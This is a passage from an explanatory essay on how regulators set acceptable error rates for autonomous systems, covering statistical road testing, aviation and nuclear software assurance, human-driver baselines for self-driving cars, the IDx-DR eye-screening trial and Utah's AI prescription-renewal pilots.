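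The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. To show that the minibuses cause fewer than three deaths per 100 million miles, the town would need 100 million miles without a death, which would take its fleet 20 years. The minibuses' true rate is two, which is better than the human drivers' rate, but they have only about a 14% chance of completing those miles without a death. After one death, the total mileage needed rises to about 158 million. A system is likely to pass on the first attempt only if its death rate is several times lower than the limit. A system with a death rate one-tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time.

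The 3/*p* rule also assumes that every test counts as valid evidence. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires test cases to be independent and to occur in the same proportions as in real use. The system must start each test in an identical state and have the same configuration as in operation. A developer that corrects the system after a failure has to test the revised version. A company that updates its driving software every month will therefore struggle to accumulate 275 million miles on any one version, and it needs a separate argument for counting miles driven by older versions.

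One way to shorten the test is to count a more frequent event. In an example from ISO 21448, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If people have one such collision per million miles, 3 million miles without a false braking event would be enough to show this. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the comparison is strict because most false braking doesn't cause a collision, but also lenient because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision that people would have had. To draw any conclusion about deaths, a company would also need to know how often such events are fatal, which may differ between software and people.

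Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed methods for reducing road testing and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace it. They also quote a draft international standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world driving as Level 2 systems. Applying the usual calculation to higher levels of automation would give infeasible test distances. The draft therefore seems to allow weaker statistical evidence for systems with less human backup, presumably on the assumption that simulation and other evidence will fill the gap.

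### Regulating how engineers build the system

Since 3 billion hours of testing is impractical, the FAA relies on what it calls development assurance. Engineers can test everything a simple system might do, but they may be unable even to list all the possible states of a complex one. The manufacturer instead has to write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, verify that the design meets them, and show that a fault in one part stays contained. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. Under DO-178, the main standard for aviation software, the most demanding level requires developers to trace the code back to requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision the code makes.

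This approach suits the way software fails. ONR explains that simple hardware fails mostly at random, so a spare is likely to work when the original breaks. Software fails when an input triggers a flaw that was there from the start, and a second copy that receives the same input will usually fail too. Finding the flaw beforehand is therefore more useful than adding copies. In a joint report published by ONR, nuclear regulators likewise say that a safety assessment of software can't be limited to testing the finished product.

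Careful development doesn't provide a failure rate, and regulators disagree about what to do without one. Aviation regulators approve software for functions that must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, without assigning a probability to the software itself. ONR is more sceptical, and generally tells inspectors to credit a computer-based system with no better than about three failures in ten demands unless the operator makes a robust case for a lower rate. It considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest rate anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, even with the best current techniques, although SIL 4 extends to one in 100,000. Where an operator uses statistical testing to support a claim of one in 10,000, ONR asks for about 46,000 tests without a failure, because it wants 99% confidence, which raises the 3 in the 3/*p* rule to 4.6.

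The FAA's good safety record in service is strong evidence that its methods work for the kinds of system it has approved so far. It's weaker evidence for a new kind of system, where ONR's caution looks more reasonable.

A second safety system can make up for the limits on the first. The Sizewell B nuclear power station needed protection that would fail at most once in 10 million demands. Its designers combined a primary system that would fail at most once in 1,000 demands with a secondary system that would fail at most once in 10,000. Proving the combined figure directly would take 30 million tests without a failure, while proving the two parts separately would take about 33,000. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. If 1% of the primary system's failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary one, the combined figure would be about one in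 100,000, or 100 times worse. The Sizewell B case relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. According to ONR, it is still an open question whether two complex computer systems can be independent enough. ONR expects a simple hardware backup where the required risk reduction exceeds what can be justified for one computer.

Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules, weaken the case for development assurance. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but they can't trace one of the millions of numbers in a neural network that way. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning proposes supplementing development assurance with "learning assurance", which requires the developer to show that the training and test data are complete and representative of the system's operating conditions, and that the trained model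 performs well on unseen data and remains stable when its inputs vary. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards, which are harder to approve because they change after testing.

Learning assurance depends heavily on test data, so the 3/*p* rule applies to it. If a runway-detection system correctly classifies 30,000 independent, representative images, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than one image in 10,000. A camera that takes one image per second produces 3,600 an hour, so an error rate just under that limit would mean about one error every three flight hours. The developer can't convert this error rate directly into a rate of dangerous failures,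 because successive images are far from independent and a single misread frame may do no harm. To reach one in a billion, the developer has to rely on safeguards outside the network, such as other sensors, a conventional monitor that can overrule it, or a pilot.

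## The human driver as the standard

The UN and Britain both compare self-driving cars with a human driver and have declined to set a maximum failure rate. The result of the comparison depends heavily on which driver they choose.

The *average driver* baseline is the number of crashes by everyone on the road divided by the miles they drive. It includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A *driver who causes no at-fault accident* is a more demanding baseline. Read literally, it excuses only collisions that other people cause. The *careful and competent driver* is the legal benchmark for human driving in Britain, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. This driver is sober and attentive and slows down for hazards, but can still have an accident. Some people want a standard stricter than good human driving,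 such as a tenth of the crashes or the best performance that the car's sensors and brakes allow.

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose people have 100 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and these drivers cover 10% of the miles but cause 40 of the crashes. Everyone else has 60 crashes in 90 million miles, or about 67 per 100 million. An automated car with 80 crashes per 100 million miles would have 20% fewer than the average driver but 20% more than sober, alert drivers.

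### A child behind a parked van

In a hypothetical case, an automated car is driving at the 30 mph speed limit along a street lined with parked vans when a child steps out from behind one, 15 meters ahead. The car starts braking after half a second, slows by 7 meters per second every second, and hits the child at about 18 mph.

A person would take longer to react. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of responses to a British call for evidence, mentions 1.6 seconds as the reaction time courts consider reasonable for human drivers. Assume that people brake as hard as the car once they react, that the average driver does 30 mph on this street, and that a careful one slows to 20 mph beside the vans.

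| Baseline | What would have happened | Verdict on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Hits the child at 30 mph, before braking | Pass |
| No at-fault accident | No collision that was the driver's fault | Pass if 30 mph was reasonable there, otherwise fail |
| Careful and competent driver | Hits the child at about 19 mph | Pass on impact speed, fail on behaviour |
| The best this car could do | Slows to 20 mph and stops almost 5 meters short | Fail |

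The car meets the careful and competent driver standard on outcome but not on behaviour, because its quick reactions make up for its lack of caution. It hit the child slightly less hard than a careful driver would have, but it had passed a row of parked vans too fast. If the child had stepped out 22 meters ahead, the car would have stopped in time, and only someone who examined its behaviour would have found anything wrong.

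### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted the same rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the car in the others. The parallel Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no mutual recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

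Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected them in force about a month after the vote, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027. For Regulation No. 185, the official notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's members on July 30, 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that date, it enters into force around January 30, 2027. The one-month figure seems to apply to the Global Technical Regulation. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, gives it for that regulation and adds that each country must complete its own rulemaking before it can enforce anything.

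Both texts require, "as a general concept", that the system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They also require it to be free of unreasonable risk, much as California does. Neither requirement sets a pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

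The manufacturer therefore has considerable freedom to decide who the competent and careful driver is. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance on the phrase, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they interpret the concept, and could either compare the car with a reference driver or assess its behaviour. Under another draft summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, no approach would rank above the others. One manufacturer could then defend the car in the van example by comparing impact speeds, while another that assessed behaviour would have to fix the same car.

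Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, objected to this vagueness in comments on the draft. It accepted the hypothetical human driver as a general concept but argued that manufacturers and regulators need objective criteria to tell whether a car matches that driver. It also warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become mere paperwork, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road.

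There is still a decent case for the UN approach. The rules cover everything from motorway driving to busy city streets, and no single set of tests would suit them all. A manufacturer also couldn't prove a low death rate before launch, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The rules partly compensate by requiring companies to monitor and report how their cars perform in service. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, likewise treats operational experience as the true test. That experience is informative only if companies report miles driven as well as crashes, which Consumer Reports asked the US regulator to require.

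### Britain's choice of driver

Britain has been debating the same phrase for years. Its two Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, consulted on three possible standards for automated vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

All the respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard, without choosing a level of safety themselves. The government of the day then proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. According to the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation document, also titled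 *Automated vehicles*, respondents objected for different reasons. Several wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", allows a stricter standard, so the Department for Transport asked for evidence between June and September 2025 on whether to set one.

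It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. Road safety and road user groups sent 11, insurers nine, and developers and manufacturers seven. No disability group replied, although many respondents worried that the vehicles might fail to recognize wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard, and others thought it was a reasonable balance. A small number doubted anybody could apply the standard, since case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and so none for careful driving.

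The department also commissioned six public workshops in three locations. Participants moderately supported the standard, and did so more strongly once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They often found its wording ambiguous. They explained it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than crash statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

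On June 17, 2026, the department published ten draft principles and proposed setting the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers. The principles mostly describe behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards in good time, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. The department expects examiners to be able to test this before a vehicle goes into service. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

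Two of the draft principles limit how a company can use averages. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would count against the hypothetical minibuses that reduced total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. Under Principle 10, the human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so it would not be enough for a company to show that its car was safer than an average driver when that average includes drunk drivers.

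The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably, which makes local comparisons difficult. Collision figures also arrive too late for the transport secretary to use them when authorizing a new vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of authorization, but they are weaker reasons not to set one for later, once a large fleet has been running for several years. The Act already requires the government to report on the fleet's performance every year, and a published target would give readers of those reports a standard to judge it by.

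The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation. Companies that want to carry passengers may need more than national approval. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in London, including road danger, congestion and accessibility.

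### Would a stricter standard save lives?

Supporters of a higher standard made three main arguments in the call for evidence. They argued that matching human drivers, even good ones, would mean accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries on British roads. They also said that a human standard is too low because automated vehicles can do things that people can't, such as watching in every direction without getting tired. Finally, they said that the public might reject the vehicles unless they are much safer than human drivers.

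The argument about current deaths is the weakest. Careless and drunk drivers cause some of those deaths, so a fleet that matched careful drivers should cause fewer. The argument from capability is better. In the van example, the car could have avoided hitting the child if it had combined its own reactions with a careful driver's speed. It seems odd to excuse a collision that the car could easily have avoided just because a person could not.

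Some evidence supports the argument about public acceptance. According to the Department for Transport, the consultancy DG Cities found that raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase support for automated vehicles, even though safety was not a priority for many of the people it surveyed. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for traditional ones, and only 3% wanted looser ones. Neither result shows that people would refuse to ride in a car that drove only as well as a careful driver.

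The main argument against a stricter standard is that it would take longer to meet, and people would die in the meantime. Developers told the department that nobody has defined or measured a standard higher than "careful and competent", and that Britain would be adding to the UN's requirements. Other respondents expected longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies in the market. One worried that very cautious cars would provoke human drivers into driving aggressively.

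How much the delay matters depends on its length and on how much safer the later cars would be. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on the trips that automated cars would take over. Cars that meet the lower standard could start now and prevent 30 of those deaths a year. Cars that meet the stricter standard would prevent 60 a year but arrive three years later. The lower standard would prevent more deaths in total until the end of the sixth year, when both totals would reach 180, and the stricter standard would have the higher total after that.

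A government could also start with the lower standard and tighten it after three years, which would prevent 270 deaths over the six years. Some respondents asked for this kind of regular review. It would work only if companies could upgrade the cars already on the road, or if the government were willing to withdraw those that fell short even though many passengers would depend on them by then.

The argument from delay would also justify a lower standard than the department's. If saving lives soon is all that matters, Britain should authorize any car that is even 5% safer than the average driver, which is well below "careful and competent". The argument assumes that the cars replace human driving, but if they mostly replaced bus trips, early deployment could increase deaths. The department's position is a compromise between these considerations, and the evidence it cites doesn't show that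 "equivalent to careful and competent" is the level that would save the most lives.

### Waymo's record

The best-known evidence is Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers in the United States, which the Department for Transport cites. It covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% each for those that injured cyclists and motorcyclists. If these figures are right, Waymo did not make its passengers safer by putting other people at greater risk.

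A separate study compared insurance claims for Waymo over 25.3 million miles with those for the overall driving population. Property damage claims were 88% lower, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. In US car insurance, people usually bring such claims against whoever they think was at fault, so claims are closer than crash counts to the baseline of a driver who causes no at-fault accident. Crash counts include crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary Waymo. A claim is still not proof of fault, and some collisions never lead to one. The study used Waymo's own data, though with a peer-reviewed method. The agreement between the two measures makes it less likely that either result depends on how somebody classified the crashes.

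Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% is less precise than it looks. If Waymo had two serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the reduction would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 98%. Even 44% would be a large improvement. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are far too few to say much about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the US average rate.

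Waymo's cars probably have fewer serious crashes per mile than careful drivers would on the same streets, although both results use ordinary drivers as the baseline and so don't test this directly. To match Waymo, careful and competent drivers would need to have only 15% as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver. In the invented figures above, sober and attentive drivers had 67% as many. Human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Britain in 2020, but that includes misjudgments that careful people also make, so removing careless drivers would not prevent all of those collisions.

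The results are harder to apply elsewhere. British streets, weather and driving habits differ from those in the American cities where Waymo operates, and under the draft British principles, locations should be comparable. The figures also cover only Waymo, so they are little evidence about Tesla, Zoox or the Chinese operators, whose cars use different software and in some cases different sensors. This matters more as the industry grows. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles.

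The mileage is also dated. The crash study covers driving only through January 2025, and the cars now on the road may run different software in different areas.

### A good average and a careless car

A fleet that drives 100 million miles might have 15 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 100. Investigators might then find that in five of the 15, the car drove past parked vans at 30 mph and hit someone who stepped out. The fleet would have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers but still drive carelessly around parked vans.

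A human driver who speeds past a school and hits a child can't avoid legal blame by pointing to 30 years of safe driving. The careful and competent standard applies to what the driver did on that street, with the information available at the time. Conversely, if a pedestrian falls in front of a car that is already moving slowly, the crash adds to the fleet's total but doesn't show that the car did anything wrong.

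This kind of fault is particularly hard to detect from averages when the driver is software. Every car in a fleet runs much the same program, so the cars can all repeat the same mistake, while careless people make different mistakes on different days. Some respondents to the British call for evidence pointed out that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. If parked vans are a small part of the driving, a flaw in handling them could persist for years without noticeably worsening the average, and people who live on streets full of parked vans would bear most of the risk. The same uniformity makes the flaw easier to correct, since one update can change every car.

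Good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee a good average safety record. The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer. That is plausible, but examiners can only watch a vehicle in a limited number of situations, and it could do well in all of them and still have a dangerous flaw that appears once in a million miles. Examiners can learn a lot about a person from a driving test partly because people who can handle a busy junction can usually handle an unfamiliar one, but software may not generalize in the same way.

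The Act's two aims require evidence of both how a vehicle behaves before it is authorized and how the fleet performs afterwards, and the two kinds of evidence can conflict. In the example, withdrawing the whole fleet would return its passengers to human drivers who have more than six times as many serious crashes. Leaving it alone would mean tolerating driving for which a person could lose their license. A regulator could instead require the company to slow its cars beside parked vehicles until it fixes the software, which would address the problem behind the five crashes while keeping the fleet's other benefits.

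## Missed cases, false alarms and agreement with doctors: autonomous medical AI

A medical test can miss a disease the patient has or raise a false alarm about one the patient doesn't have. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Anyone who sets an acceptable error rate for a diagnostic AI has to limit both kinds of error, because a system can score perfectly on one measure by calling everybody sick or everybody healthy.

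In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that causes vision loss in more than 24,000 Americans a year. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. Patients with more than mild disease go to an eye specialist, and the rest should have another exam in a year. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

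### Where to put the cutoff

Many diagnostic systems compute a score and report disease when the score passes a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist. The table compares three cutoffs for 1,000 patients, 238 of whom have the disease. The middle row uses IDx-DR's results, and the other two rows are invented.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
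|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 12 | 152 |
| Middle | 87.2% | 90.7% | 30 | 71 |
| High | 75% | 96% | 60 | 30 |

Moving from the middle cutoff to the low one finds about 19 more cases but causes 82 more false alarms, or 4.4 per extra case found. Moving from the middle cutoff to the high one avoids 40 false alarms but misses 29 more cases, or 1.4 false alarms avoided per extra missed case. A clinic that chooses the middle cutoff is therefore implicitly treating a missed case as between 1.4 and 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

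More generally, let *q* be the share of patients who have the disease, *M* the cost of a missed case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If a lower cutoff raises sensitivity by *a* and reduces specificity by *b*, it saves *qaM* per patient in missed cases and adds (1 − *q*)*bF* in false alarms. Lowering the cutoff pays when

*M*/*F* > (1 − *q*)*b* / (*qa*).

The right-hand side depends on *q*, so a cutoff that suits one clinic may not suit another. If only 5% of the patients had the disease, moving from the middle cutoff to the low one would cause 26 extra false alarms for each extra case found, instead of 4.4.

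### What IDx-DR had to achieve

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. The researchers compared IDx-DR with a specialist reading center in Wisconsin, where three experienced readers graded wider, stereoscopic photographs by majority vote. They could compare the results for 819 patients. IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% come from a statistical model that the researchers had chosen in advance, partly to correct specificity for the extra high-risk patients they recruited midway through.

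Abràmoff and colleagues give the required performance as a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%, but these were the levels they assumed when planning the trial. To succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial ruled out 75% but not 83%. Another 40 patients had no completed grading from Wisconsin. When the researchers assumed, as a worst case, that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the system would still have passed.

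The researchers write only that these limits reflected expected enrollment and regulatory requirements, and that they had discussed them with the FDA. British regulators derived Concorde's limit from an accident rate, but the trial report contains no comparable derivation. The researchers do explain that they set the sensitivity target higher because a missed case endangers the patient, whereas a false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, who can see that no treatment is necessary.

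IDx-DR's 87% detection rate looks better when compared with that of doctors. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Even at 73%, they would miss 64 of the 238 cases in the example, about twice as many as IDx-DR. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. If half of the 1,000 patients saw an ophthalmologist who detected 73% of cases and the other half had no exam, 151 cases would go undetected. A system that misses one case in eight can therefore do a lot of good if it reaches people who would otherwise get no exam. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders. However, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

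### What the two rates leave out

Sensitivity counts every missed case equally, however severe. Judged by the Wisconsin photographs, 38 patients had vision-threatening disease, and IDx-DR found 37 of them. When the researchers added a scan that detects swelling in the retina, the total rose to 51, of which IDx-DR found 47. Most of the missed cases were therefore milder, and another exam a year later might catch them in time, though the same software may repeat its mistake on the same eye.

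Neither rate includes 33 people for whom IDx-DR couldn't get good enough images, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sent such patients home instead of referring them to a specialist, the share of cases detected would fall to 83%. IDx-DR also didn't flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the researchers estimated that about two of them had some form of it. These were not errors, since the system screens for only one disease, but an ophthalmologist might have noticed the enlarged cups.

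An almost identical system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. A clinic relying on that figure would have expected to miss seven of its 238 cases instead of 30. In the trial, staff with four hours of training took the photographs, and the Wisconsin readers had better images than the AI did.

The mix of errors also depends on which patients are tested. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a prevalence of 23.8% (although 198 of 819 is 24.2%), but recruiting extra high-risk patients raised it. Of the 500 participants recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. In a clinic with healthier patients, the prevalence might be 5%.

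| Per 1,000 patients | 23.8% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 238 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 6 |
| False alarms | 71 | 88 |
| Total errors | 101 | 95 |
| Share of referred patients who have the disease | 75% | 33% |

A single error rate would be about 10% in both clinics and would not show that one of them misses five times as many cases. It could also make a useless system look better than a working one. At 5% prevalence, a program that cleared everybody would make 50 errors per 1,000 patients, about half as many as IDx-DR.

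### How the FDA judges the next device

US law requires the FDA to weigh a diagnostic device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness, but it sets no maximum error rate. The agency considers how large and likely the benefits are, how severe and frequent the harms are, what happens to patients after a wrong result, how uncertain the evidence is, and what alternatives exist. A sensitivity of 87% is easier to accept in a test for an eye disease that usually progresses slowly than in a test that decides whether to send someone with chest pain home.

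IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the FDA assessed it as a new type of device. Developers of later systems can take a shorter route by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which broadly means it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Two rival autonomous eye-screening systems reached the market this way, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022.

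The approach resembles GAMAB, the principle that a new system should be at least as good as existing ones, and shares its weakness that the result depends on the choice of comparison. Suppose a developer offers a system with the low cutoff in the first table, which misses about 19 fewer patients per 1,000 than IDx-DR but causes 82 more false alarms. Whether it is "as safe and effective" depends on how many extra false alarms avoiding one missed case would justify, and the FDA has to make that judgment even if it never states a ratio. Sensitivity could also drop from 87% to 77% in five generations if each new device could fall two percentage points short of the last and still count as equivalent. A fixed minimum alongside the comparison would prevent that.

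The FDA has been much more permissive about AI agents that prescribe. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for a pilot and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah's waiver can't override federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether a more recent Utah system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether only licensed human doctors may do what it does. While those questions remain open, Utah is in effect deciding how accurate a prescribing agent has to be.

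### Utah's pilot and its missing pass mark

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for Utah residents. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. The AI also checks a prescription database, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

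Doctronic and the state of Utah signed the terms in October 2025, and the system went live in January 2026. Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | When doctors review renewals | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives them | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
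| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, in 5–10% of cases | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Schedule B lists these measures as benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them, such as a minimum rate of agreement or a maximum number of harmful renewals. Like California's mileage requirement for self-driving cars, it specifies an amount of experience instead of a level of performance. The company has to report complaints and adverse outcomes, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the limit in practice depends on what officials will tolerate.

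The same office later set minimum rates of agreement with doctors for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Samples of this size can measure agreement reasonably well, but they are too small to rule out rare, serious harm. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250, the state could conclude from the 3/*p* rule, with 95% confidence, only that such renewals were rarer than about one in 83. If they found none among 1,250, the figure would be one in 417. Doctronic's list contains about 190 drugs, so 250 renewals average 1.3 per drug, and the system could have left phase 1 before a doctor had checked its handling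 of some drugs.

### What the first results show

Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of 500 cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The cases were urgent-care telehealth visits, in which patients typically have a new complaint, not renewals of long-term drugs. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases, so the two differed on the diagnosis about 95 times but on the treatment only four times. That is possible if many minor illnesses call for the same treatment, but it shows that the rate of agreement depends heavily on whether one compares diagnoses or treatments.

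Utah published the first results for actual renewals in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they covered a small sample over five months and that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI escalated a case instead of recommending renewal, doctors considered the escalation overly cautious 31% of the time. For 1,000 requests, these percentages would give the following:

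| AI's decision | Doctors' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The table gives a sensitivity and specificity for the agent if "needs a doctor" replaces "has the disease". If the first doctor's verdict is correct, 258 requests needed a doctor and the AI escalated 193 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If the second doctor is right whenever the two disagree, only 215 requests needed a doctor, and sensitivity rises to 90%. Specificity barely changes, at 88% or 89%. For the same set of decisions, the share of requests needing a doctor that the agent failed to escalate is therefore 25% or 10%, depending on which doctor is right.

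The rise from 91% to 97% is also partly due to the review procedure. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The 97% therefore counts every recommendation that at least one doctor approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them (33), both doctors would have approved 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%.

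Neither published figure would meet Legion's limit of 98%, if the office calculated agreement the same way for both companies. That doesn't mean Doctronic's AI is dangerous, since a doctor who asks for more information hasn't concluded that the renewal is wrong. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

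Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious escalations. Moving the cutoff this way would eliminate some of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it might also eliminate some of the 193 that doctors considered appropriate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, describes the same overcaution as good. The company bears some of the cost of an unnecessary escalation because it has to pay a doctor to look at the case, while the patient bears most of the risk of a bad renewal.

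### When doctors disagree with one another

Officials also report in the slides that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible benchmark, because no system can agree with two doctors who disagree, but it doesn't measure whether the AI is right.

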